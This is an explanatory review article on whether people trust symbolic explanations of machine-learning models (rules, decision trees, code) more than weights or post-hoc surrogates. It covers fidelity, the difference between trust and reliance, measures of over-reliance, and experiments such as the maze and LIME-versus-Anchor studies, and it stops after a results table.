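# Do people trust symbolic explanations of machine-learning models more? The experimental evidence

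## What is being compared and how trust is measured

A symbolic explanation describes a machine-learning model in separate statements that a person can read: if-then rules, a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision), a formula in logic, or a few lines of program code. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, and many compute with so many numbers that nobody can tell from reading them why the model gave a particular answer. These models are called black boxes, as are some quite simple models that their owners keep secret. Explainable AI, the field that tries to show people what these models do, has symbolic roots. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) recounts how expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s ran on readable rules, and how MYCIN, a medical one, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. The paper reviews 273 studies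 that combine symbols with neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple arithmetic units. Rules and trees are still the most common kind of explanation in that literature, but few studies show the explanations to people.

Researchers often give trust as a reason for explaining models, but their experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations increase it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suspect that this is partly because different teams measure different things and call them all trust. The term "symbolic" causes similar confusion. It describes how an explanation is written, but people often use it as if it also described how the explanation relates to the model.

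### The form of an explanation and its relation to the model

In an invented example, a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €15,000, missed one payment in the past twelve months and has held the same job for six years.

The explanation might be written as a rule: if debt is more than 40% of yearly income and the applicant missed a payment in the past twelve months, refuse; otherwise approve. This applicant's debt is 50% of income and they missed a payment, so both conditions hold.

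An explanation written as weights gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Many papers call this "feature attribution". Suppose the score starts at +1.0, and the weights are −0.9 for the debt, −0.6 for the missed payment and +0.3 for the six years in one job. The final score is −0.2, and the model refuses anyone below zero.

Written as a short program, it might be:

```
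def decide(income, debt, missed_payments):
    debt_share = debt / income
    if debt_share > 0.40 and missed_payments >= 1:
        return "refuse"
    return "approve"
```

And as a sentence: "We refused the loan because your debts are high for your income and you recently missed a payment."

All four fit the same refusal, but a reader learns different things from each. The applicant can work out from the rule that paying off €3,000 would be enough, since a debt of €12,000 is exactly 40% of income. The weights don't give this threshold, but they show that the debt counted 1.5 times as much as the missed payment and that the steady job helped, neither of which appears in the rule. The program has the same content as the rule, but anyone can run it on a thousand other applicants. The sentence is the easiest to understand but also the vaguest, since "high for your income" could mean 30% or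 80%.

The rule and the program are symbolic, but the weights are not. Sentences are a borderline case because a sentence can state a whole rule or almost nothing. Sentences can also come from different sources. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares weights put into words with a language model's own explanations of its answers.

The applicant cannot tell from reading the rule how it relates to the bank's model. If the bank applies exactly this rule to everybody, the rule is the model. It is a transparent model (many papers say "interpretable model"), which means it is simple enough for a person to read directly. The explanation cannot misdescribe the model because the two are the same thing. But suppose the bank runs a neural network with 300 inputs, and an analyst has fitted the same rule, word for word, to imitate it. The rule is then a post-hoc explanation, which someone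 produced separately for a model that already existed. More specifically, it is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a black box and is used to explain it.

Weights can also serve as either a transparent model or a post-hoc explanation. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count scoring systems among the transparent models, along with decision trees and rule lists. A scoring system is little more than a set of weights that the user adds up. For post-hoc explanations, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) defines a surrogate as a linear model, a decision tree or a set of rules, whichever the analyst chooses to fit.

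| Form | As the model itself | As a post-hoc account of a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or a tree | The bank applies the rule to every applicant | An analyst fits the rule to a neural network's decisions |
| Weights | The bank adds up points on a scorecard | An analyst fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one applicant |
| Program | The bank runs the lines of code above | A search procedure finds code that reproduces the network's decisions |
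| Sentence | Rare, since few models compute with sentences | A language model gives a reason after its answer |

A reasoning trace, the series of steps that a language model writes before its answer, fits the last row badly. A reader cannot tell from the trace whether the answer depends on those steps or the model reached it some other way.

"Symbolic", "post-hoc" and "transparent" are therefore no set of rival classes from which an experimenter picks one. A surrogate rule list is symbolic and post-hoc at once, and a rule list that makes the decisions is symbolic and transparent. This matters a good deal for reading experiments. If a study sets a readable decision tree against a neural network with weights attached, it changes two things together. Participants who prefer the tree may like its form, or they may like knowing that it is the real decision procedure. (The two models may also differ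 in accuracy, which is a third difference.)

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the relation between explanation and model fixed when they compared two well-known methods, LIME and Anchor. Both methods are post-hoc and work on any black box. An analyst makes up many variants of a case, collects the black box's answer to each, and fits something simple to those answers, which is a weighted sum in LIME and a list of rules in Anchor. When the conditions of an Anchor rule hold, the black box will very probably give the same answer as in the original case. The rule gives no guidance about cases that do not meet its conditions.

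Explanations also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global explanations, which cover the patterns in a model as a whole, from local ones, which cover a single decision. Its example of a local explanation is also for a refused loan. The bank's rule is global because it includes "otherwise approve". Without those two words, it would be local and much less useful to the next applicant.

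Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether an explanation is the model itself or a later account of a black box. Hase and Bansal cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the view that a model is interpretable only if people can directly understand its computations, and that post-hoc explanations are approximations which may mislead, but they do not adopt the distinction themselves. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ideally judge both kinds of explanation by quality alone. That works well enough for testing whether a person can predict a model's behaviour, because the source of the help makes no difference. It works less well for deciding whether trust is deserved, because a surrogate can differ from the model it approximates and lead people to trust behaviour the model does not have.

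### How closely a surrogate matches its model

Fidelity (many papers say "faithfulness") is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For a surrogate that sorts cases into classes, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the usual formula:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = g(x_i)\right]$$

Here *f* is the original model, *g* is the surrogate, *n* is the number of cases, and the bracket equals 1 when the two give the same answer and 0 when they differ. Fidelity is the share of cases on which they agree. Suppose the bank runs 200 past applications through both its neural network and the fitted rule. Both refuse 62 applicants, both approve 118, and they differ on 20. Fidelity is 180/200, or 0.90.

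Fidelity does not measure whether the network or the rule makes good lending decisions. If the network wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, a rule with high fidelity rejects them too. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists on separating fidelity from performance because a surrogate is meant to reproduce the model, including its errors.

The 0.90 also depends on which 200 cases the bank chose. Suppose all 20 disagreements fall among the 40 applicants whose debts lie between 35% and 45% of income. The rule then matches the network for all of the other 160 applicants but for only half of these 40, who are the most likely to ask for a reason. Burger found a milder version of this pattern in a synthetic test. He trained a small neural network, picked 50 points where it was almost exactly undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared gap between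 the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the points themselves, about twice as large. This factor of two may not hold elsewhere, because all 50 points lay on the network's dividing line, where it is hardest for a simple surrogate to match the network.

In a second experiment, Burger examined the synthetic cases that local explanation methods depend on. He generated them by adding random noise to census records in two different ways. With either method, about 73% of the cases broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative. Fidelity on such a sample largely measures whether the explanation agrees with the model about people who could not exist. A transparent model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation, so the two agree on every case.

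### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this literature comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour, namely how far a person follows the system. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or decide that doing so isn't worth the effort.

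Researchers measure trust with a questionnaire, such as a widely used 12-item scale, and average the answers. They measure reliance by observing what people do. When the answer is a number, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the system's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first values a flat at €100,000, sees the AI's estimate of €140,000 and settles on €130,000 has moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75. When the answer is yes or no, the simplest measure is the share of cases in which the person ends up with the AI's answer.

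Scharowski and colleagues use two experiments from 2019 to show how confusion arises. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and reported that some explanations increased trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues explained a university-admissions algorithm and reported no effect on trust, which they measured with a survey. The teams measured different things under the same name, which makes their results look contradictory. Even within one group of people, the two measures agree only moderately, with a correlation of .425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

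Watching people shows what they do better than asking them, but counting how often they follow an AI doesn't show whether they follow it in the right cases. For example, suppose an AI is right on six of ten yes-or-no cases. Person A follows it every time. Person B follows it on five of the six cases where it is right and one of the four where it is wrong, and overrides it on the other four. Person C also follows it six times, but chooses those cases badly.

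| | AI right (6 cases) | AI wrong (4 cases) | Times followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | follows 6 | follows 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Person B | follows 5, overrides 1 | follows 1, overrides 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Person C | follows 2, overrides 4 | follows 4 | 6 | 2 |

A person's correct decisions are the AI's right answers they followed plus its wrong answers they overrode. For B that is 5 + 3 = 8. B relies on the AI less than A does but decides better. C relies on it as often as B does but decides very badly. If an explanation made B behave like A, reliance would rise from 60% to 100%. A team that measured trust by how often people follow the AI would report a success, even though B's decisions had got worse.

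Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) calculate in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* how accurate a person's decisions can be, given how often they follow an AI's advice. In one example, the AI is right on seven of ten cases and the person follows it on seven, so anywhere from 40% to 100% of the decisions can be correct. If the AI is right 60% of the time, a person who follows it in fewer than two of ten cases must score lower than the AI alone.

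Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. B partly does this, and doing it perfectly would score ten. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, as A does four times and B once. Under-reliance means overriding it when it is right, as B does once. Error recovery is the share of the system's wrong answers that a person replaces with the right one, which is 3 out of 4 for B and none for A. Overriding a wrong answer always recovers the error on a yes-or-no question, but with five possible diagnoses the doctor may swap one wrong answer for another. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar split, defining reliance as the probability of following the AI and separating it from the ability to tell cases apart, so that an analyst can see which of the two hurt a person's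 performance more.

B's single case of over-reliance may not be what it looks like. Perhaps B would have made the same mistake without any AI. To find out, researchers ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's advice, then take a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of calibrated reliance, and 20 of them used this procedure. Where the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the outcome, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Only the disagreements count. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, turn them into two ratios:

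- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

Suppose B's first answers disagreed with the AI on three of the six cases where the AI was right, and B switched to the AI's answer on two of them. Relative AI reliance is then 2/3. Suppose B also disagreed on three of the four cases where the AI was wrong and kept the right answer each time, so relative self-reliance is 3/3. On the fourth, B had already given the same wrong answer as the AI. B and the AI would then have scored six each alone, and together they score eight.

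Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. They argue that in many real jobs nobody decides alone first, and that people may stick to their first answer. They prefer to study people who see the advice from the start.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise a deeper objection to the idea of calibrated reliance itself. They call the definition above outcome-graded, because it depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose a nurse would be right on 60% of some kind of case and a system is right on 95%. Following the system is the sensible policy, but on the one case in twenty where it fails, the nurse is still counted as over-relying on it. Fok and Weld would rather grade the strategy, by whether the person deferred when the AI was more likely to be right, given what was known beforehand. Their objection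 is fair when judging the nurse, but the outcome-graded measure is still useful for judging explanations. A person could learn from an accuracy figure alone that the system is usually more likely to be right, so an explanation ought to add something about the case at hand.

### Understanding, and how experiments test it

In most of these experiments, understanding a model means being able to predict what it will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tests of this. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and a case, and has to predict the model's output, even if that output is mistaken. For example, someone who has read the bank's rule should predict approval for an applicant with debts at 60% of income and no missed payments. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and its output, and has to find a change to the input that would change the output. For the refused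 applicant, one such change is paying off €3,000.

Hase and Bansal changed the second test. Their participants saw a case that was already edited and predicted what the model would do with it, instead of looking for an edit themselves. They chose this version because it is easier to run on a large scale than one that needs creative answers. The two versions test different skills, but papers use the same name for both. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies the prediction version to language models. The text stays the same while the question about it changes, and a predictor guesses the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

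Both tests are easy to invalidate. A LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, so participants who see it alongside the case they are asked about can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases other than the explained ones. They mixed cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer would not help. They also required a prediction for every case, because a narrow rule looks better if people can skip cases it does not cover.

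Low fidelity can also be mistaken for low understanding. If the bank actually uses the neural network to decide, and the network rejects the applicant with debts at 60%, the participant who predicted approval scores zero despite having read the rule correctly.

Understanding a model does not necessarily raise trust in it. A participant may learn to predict the bank's rule perfectly, notice that it ignores savings, and trust it less. If the rule leads to bad loans, this drop in trust is a good result, but it would count as a failure in a study where only higher trust is treated as success.

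Study design also affects how much confidence a measured difference between two explanations deserves. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one kind of explanation, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every kind, and the researchers compare each person's results across them. Groups can differ by chance, especially when they are small, while people who see several explanations carry over what they learned from the first. Hase and Bansal combined elements of both designs. They randomly assigned each of 32 students to one combination of method and dataset, and measured how well each student predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing the explanations. Ten of the students returned for a second round with a new method and new data.

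## Why symbolic explanations might earn more trust, and why they might not

There are two arguments for expecting people to trust symbolic explanations more. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a model people can read deserves more trust because it is its own explanation. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that people communicate in symbols, so machines should explain their decisions in symbols too. The arguments conflict when a bank fits a symbolic rule to its neural network to explain the network's decisions, because Kambhampati's group would welcome the rule, while Rudin would tell the bank to replace the network with a model people can read.

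### Surrogates are sometimes wrong

Rudin argues that if a surrogate agreed with its black box on every case, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that can't replace its black box must therefore differ from it on some cases. She also assumes that the reader can't tell which ones. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and someone who doesn't know which ones are wrong can't trust any of them. Rudin concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

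The premises don't support a conclusion this strong. People sensibly use weather forecasts and medical tests that are wrong one time in ten. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong, as when a rule covers some cases and gives no answer for the rest. But the argument works well for a refused loan applicant, who gets a single explanation and can't find out whether it is among the tenth that are wrong.

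A surrogate can also predict a model's outputs correctly while misrepresenting how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be rearrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple weighted sum that included race to COMPAS, then claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate that uses race could predict the scores well while describing a calculation that COMPAS never makes.

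Switching to transparent models would be hard to justify if they were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data and the team could correct them. She also reports that three if-then rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With 130 inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

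These points concern which models deserve trust. They predict what people will do only if people notice which models deserve it. People who notice should trust a rule list that makes the decisions more than an identical list fitted to a black box's outputs. Whether a transparent model is a set of rules or a scorecard should matter much less to them.

Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, tested part of Rudin's case in a computational experiment without human subjects. They trained a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, on 60% of each dataset. They then used a method called GLocalX to collect a rule-based explanation for each case in another 20% of the data and merge these into a surrogate, a single set of rules that imitates the forest. For comparison, they used JRip, a classic rule learner, to learn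 rules directly from the data without using the forest. They tested on the remaining 20%.

| Dataset | Accuracy, surrogate | Accuracy, JRip | Fidelity to forest, surrogate | Fidelity to forest, JRip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 0.762 | 0.839 | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Credit risk (German) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.809 |
| Mortality (NHANES I) | 0.788 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.838 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.836 |

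JRip agreed with the forest more often than the surrogate, GLocalX, did on all four datasets, even though only the surrogate had access to the forest. Mahya and Fürnkranz explain that two well-trained models of the same data will tend to agree. The comparison was somewhat unequal, since JRip learned from 80% of each dataset and GLocalX from 20%. JRip also used 28 rules on the income data while GLocalX used 10, but a surrogate with 26 rules did no better (0.929).

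They ran a similar comparison for weights on six datasets. The transparent model was GA2M, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. The post-hoc method was MAPLE, which fits a weighted sum around each case. According to the paper's text, GA2M did better on every dataset, but in the results table MAPLE was more accurate on credit-card fraud and had higher fidelity on the bank data. The researchers also put MAPLE at a disadvantage by averaging its weights over all cases, which discards the local detail it is designed to provide.

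The rules differed a great deal. On the income data, one of the surrogate's rules predicted a high income for people aged 41 to 49 who worked at least 57 hours a week. One of JRip's predicted it for married people with capital gains of at least 5,178. Both rule sets agreed with the forest about 95% of the time, so fidelity could not show which set, if either, gave the forest's own reasons. This fits a harsh criticism of post-hoc explanations, that any match between them and the model's real reasoning is a matter of chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that criticism before defending such explanations. When different explanations fit equally well, the model's owner can also choose a convenient one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations are of very limited use when the explainer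 and the reader have opposing interests. A complicated model may have no single true reason for a decision, which makes a false reason hard to contest.

JRip's rules would explain the forest's predictions no better than the surrogate's would. Their advantage is that a bank could use them in place of the forest. But the results don't include the forest's accuracy, so they don't show what the bank would lose by switching.

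### People need symbols they share with the machine

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that machines should explain their decisions in concepts that people already have. Their premises are about people, and they leave open whether machines should reason in symbols internally. A machine could instead show raw material, such as highlighted parts of an image or a recording of a movement, but they think this puts too heavy a mental load on people once a task has many steps and explicit rules. People could also learn to read the machine's internal representations, but the paper calls this a poor way to design our own future.

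The group built a system that does this for plans. The user supplies a list of concepts, with examples of scenes where each one does and doesn't apply, and the system learns to recognise them. When the user asks why the machine chose a different plan from the one they expected, the system samples the machine's behaviour and uses those concepts to work out which conditions an action needs and roughly what it costs. It might answer that the expected plan fails because it needs an unlocked door. If the system can't build an explanation from the list, it can detect that a concept is missing.

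By this argument, a symbolic explanation should help more than highlighted pixels or raw numbers, even when it is post-hoc, but only if the symbols mean something to the reader. The rule "If component 17 exceeds 0.4, refuse" is as symbolic as a rule about debt, but it is useless to a loan applicant. Kambhampati and colleagues make the same point about symbols that machines invent to work more efficiently.

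The translation can also introduce errors. The system may incorrectly identify whether a concept applies, or express the reason for its decision in the concepts it has, even if they fit poorly. A person would then receive a clear explanation in familiar words that misdescribes the decision, which is Rudin's objection to surrogates. The paper is a research proposal and includes no experiment on whether people trust such explanations.

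### Testing a model instead of reading it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He treats an AI as a tool, and trust in it as a judgement about how likely it is to do a specified job on specified kinds of cases. The evidence for that judgement is the tool's behaviour, and someone who can run a model on any data they like can collect it without knowing how the model works. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines in this way, and heart patients gradually come to trust a new pacemaker by checking their pulse by hand.

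Shen uses the example of software to argue that reading a model is not enough. Engineers can read every line of a large program but still test it, because reading misses too many faults, and nobody approves a drug on theory alone. He concedes that people can judge a simple model by reading it, which would seem to cover a two-line lending rule. But reading the rule tells them only whom the bank will refuse, and they would need data to find out whether those people would have repaid.

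Shen's argument depends on who has access to the model. A bank's staff or a regulator may be able to run it thousands of times, but an applicant usually can't run it at all. Testing also requires a clear definition of success and enough cases like the ones the model will be used on. Shen accepts that readable models help when either is missing, and that they are especially good at exposing faults. For example, researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the pictures. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will struggle with pictures of chocolate sauce that don't include a spoon.

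If Shen is right, a good test record should raise justified trust at least as much as a readable rule does, and reading a model's rule should be most useful for lowering trust in faulty models. He also warns that readability can lead people to trust a model more than they should. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), for instance, reports that transparency made people worse at correcting a model's mistakes.

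### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide a single case only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their clearest example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or take the answer on faith. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution takes a long search but checking one is quick.

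Most explanations don't offer such a check. In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, including praise for the special effects. The highlights look convincing, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the explanation describes the AI's reasoning perfectly, the reader can't spot the error without reading the whole review. A person may also reject a correct answer after noticing that the AI reached it for a bad reason.

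Fok and Weld compared this idea with 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. All five results in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

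The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known. None of the 29 results came from rules, decision trees or program code. Most of the explanations were weights or highlights, and the rest were mainly reasons in ordinary language. How the argument applies to symbolic explanations can therefore only be inferred. A loan applicant can use the bank's rule to check that the bank applied it correctly, but not to check that they would default, since that depends on the future. By contrast, a reader who checks each step of a mathematical proof has checked the answer. On this view, symbolic explanations should help with problems whose solutions can be checked and make little difference to predictions about people.

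Fidelity matters much less to Fok and Weld's argument than to Rudin's. If an AI finds a path by guesswork and then draws it, the drawing doesn't show how the AI found it, but a person can still check the path. They limit this claim to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations help people find faults in a model or judge how it will do on new data. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger when an organisation is choosing or auditing a model, and Fok and Weld's is stronger when someone has to act on one answer.

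### The cost of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose a person loses 10 points for accepting a wrong answer, and the AI errs 20% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer loses 2 points per case on average, so a check that finds every error, and lets the person correct it without further loss or effort, is worth up to 2 points. Reading an explanation that allows such a check is worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to losing 1 point, but not if it is equivalent to losing 3. A check that catches only half the errors is worth at most 1 point.

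*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a formula for a related choice, between following an AI and solving the problem oneself. A person does best to follow the AI when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Here *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of solving the problem, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. With no reward, a penalty of 10 and an effort of 1, a person does better by following an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. People can therefore over-rely on an AI without trusting it too much, even if they know exactly how accurate it is.

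Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants solved mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right on 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot studies. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its path. When its answer was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

In the first study, the researchers varied the size of the maze. They predicted that highlighted paths would reduce over-reliance on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) and hard ones (50 by 50), but not on easy ones (10 by 10), which people could solve quickly anyway. The paths did reduce over-reliance on hard mazes and made no clear difference on easy ones. On medium mazes, the estimate also pointed to a reduction, but its uncertainty range included zero.

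The second study matters most for symbolic explanations. It compared the highlighted path with the same kind of path written as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". People over-relied more with the written path on both medium and hard mazes, and it worked no better than no explanation. The written path is more symbolic and uses words that everyone knows, but it failed because readers had to trace each word back onto the maze. This is a problem for any general claim that symbols are easier for people, though Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols in addition to images and have more complex tasks in mind. Which format is easiest to check seems to depend on the task.

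In the third study, the researchers made the AI's errors as obvious as they could by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth study, people over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to get an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the reduction until participants were roughly indifferent between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

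Together, the studies support the cost-benefit account well, but only in a narrow setting. A wrong answer in these mazes always came with a visibly broken path, whereas real explanations often look fine when the answer is wrong. The stakes were also small. The researchers deliberately excluded trust as a factor, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was, so the results concern reliance rather than trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, but they did not test this interpretation on those tasks.

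### Why showing reasons can make advice less persuasive

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that an AI that reveals its reasons may persuade people less often. In one version of the model, a doctor has to decide whether a patient is ill. The patient's scan has two features. One reveals whether the patient is ill and the other is noise, but nobody knows for certain which is which. The doctor and the AI each look at both features and judge which one matters. Either may overlook a sign of disease, but neither ever sees a sign that isn't there. The doctor is perfectly rational and, to begin with, cares only about being right.

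Suppose the doctor thinks the patient is healthy and the AI disagrees. Either she overlooked a sign in the feature she considers important (which Li and colleagues call an attention difference), or she and the AI disagree about which feature is important (a comprehension difference). An interpretable AI shows her which it is. If she overlooked something, she always changes her mind, but if it is a comprehension difference, she does so only when her skill at judging which feature matters is below a certain threshold.

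An opaque AI gives only its recommendation, so the doctor can't tell whether she overlooked a sign or she and the AI disagree about what matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she overlooked a sign in 60% of such disagreements, and the patient is then ill 90% of the time. In the other 40%, they disagree about what matters, and the patient is ill 30% of the time. The overall chance of illness is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so she follows the opaque AI every time and is right in 66% of these cases. With the interpretable AI, she follows the recommendation only when she overlooked something, so she agrees with it 60% of the time but is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% of cases.

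Li and colleagues prove more generally that the skill threshold below which an opaque AI always persuades the doctor is at least as high as the threshold for an interpretable AI in a comprehension difference. For very skilled doctors, the interpretable AI can be more persuasive, because they may discount a bare recommendation but still accept evidence of something they missed. Seeing the reasons never makes a rational, accuracy-seeking doctor less accurate on average, and it can help even when she and the AI agree, by revealing a sign she overlooked.

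The advantage can disappear when doctors care about their reputation. Li and colleagues model doctors who want to look skilled and whose evaluators can see how they respond to the AI. When the AI's reasons are visible, doctors who defer to it on a question of judgement look less skilled. Less skilled doctors therefore reject good advice, as a highly skilled doctor would. An opaque AI hides the cause of the disagreement, so they can follow it without embarrassment. Under the model's assumptions, the opaque AI leads to more accurate decisions overall if highly skilled doctors are rare enough.

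The result about persuasion also depends on which mistakes people and machines make. If they never overlooked a sign but sometimes saw one that wasn't there, an opaque AI would be no more persuasive than an interpretable one, and could be less so.

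## Experiments on predicting what a model will do

A readable rule helps a loan applicant only if they can work out what it implies for their own case. Since 2011, several teams have tested whether people can do this, using forward simulation (predicting the model's output) or counterfactual simulation (working with a changed input). Such tests are based on the idea that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets someone reproduce the model's behaviour on new cases (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026).

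These tests measure understanding, not trust, and participants didn't have to rely on the model for anything. Researchers can connect the two only if they also ask participants about trust, as they did in some comparisons of trees, text and programs. Prediction scores still matter because Rudin and Kambhampati's group both assume in their arguments that people can apply the symbols they read.

Three early studies got conflicting results, probably in large part because they gave people quite different tasks. People did better with rules than with weights in one study, gained more from weights than from rules in another, and did much better with trees than with weights in the third.

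### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of writing down a model that sorts cases into classes: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules. A decision table is a grid with a column for every combination of conditions. The bank's lending rule would need four columns, because debt can be high or low and the applicant may or may not have missed a payment. Oblique rules have conditions that add several inputs together, such as "if 0.6 × debt − 0.2 × income is above 1,000, refuse".

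People answered questions about the models more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and they voted tables the easiest to use. A table, a tree and a list of rules can all describe the same model, so layout alone can affect how well people understand it. Symbolic explanations therefore vary in how difficult they are to understand.

### Rules against weights as explanations of a black box

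*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced Anchor, the rule-based method that Hase and Bansal later tested. The three researchers designed it to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method, which explains a decision with weights. For example, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight when a black-box model rates the review "This movie is not bad". A reader may then expect "not" to count in favour of other films too, although in "not good" it does the opposite. The weights describe the model's behaviour on reviews similar to this one, but the reader can't tell how far that behaviour extends.

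An anchor is a rule with explicit conditions, such as "if a review contains both 'not' and 'bad', the model will call it positive". To find such a rule, the algorithm starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time. After each addition, it checks how often the model gives the same answer as it did for the original review when tested on variants that still meet the conditions. It looks for rules that hold for at least 95% of these variants and prefers the one that applies to the most cases.

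Ribeiro and colleagues tested both methods on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students first saw ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when they were very confident.

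| Data and explanations seen | LIME: cases answered | LIME: right when answered | Anchor: cases answered | Anchor: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Income, two | 78.5% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 87.4% |
| Reoffending, one | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Reoffending, two | 63.1% | 72.9% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

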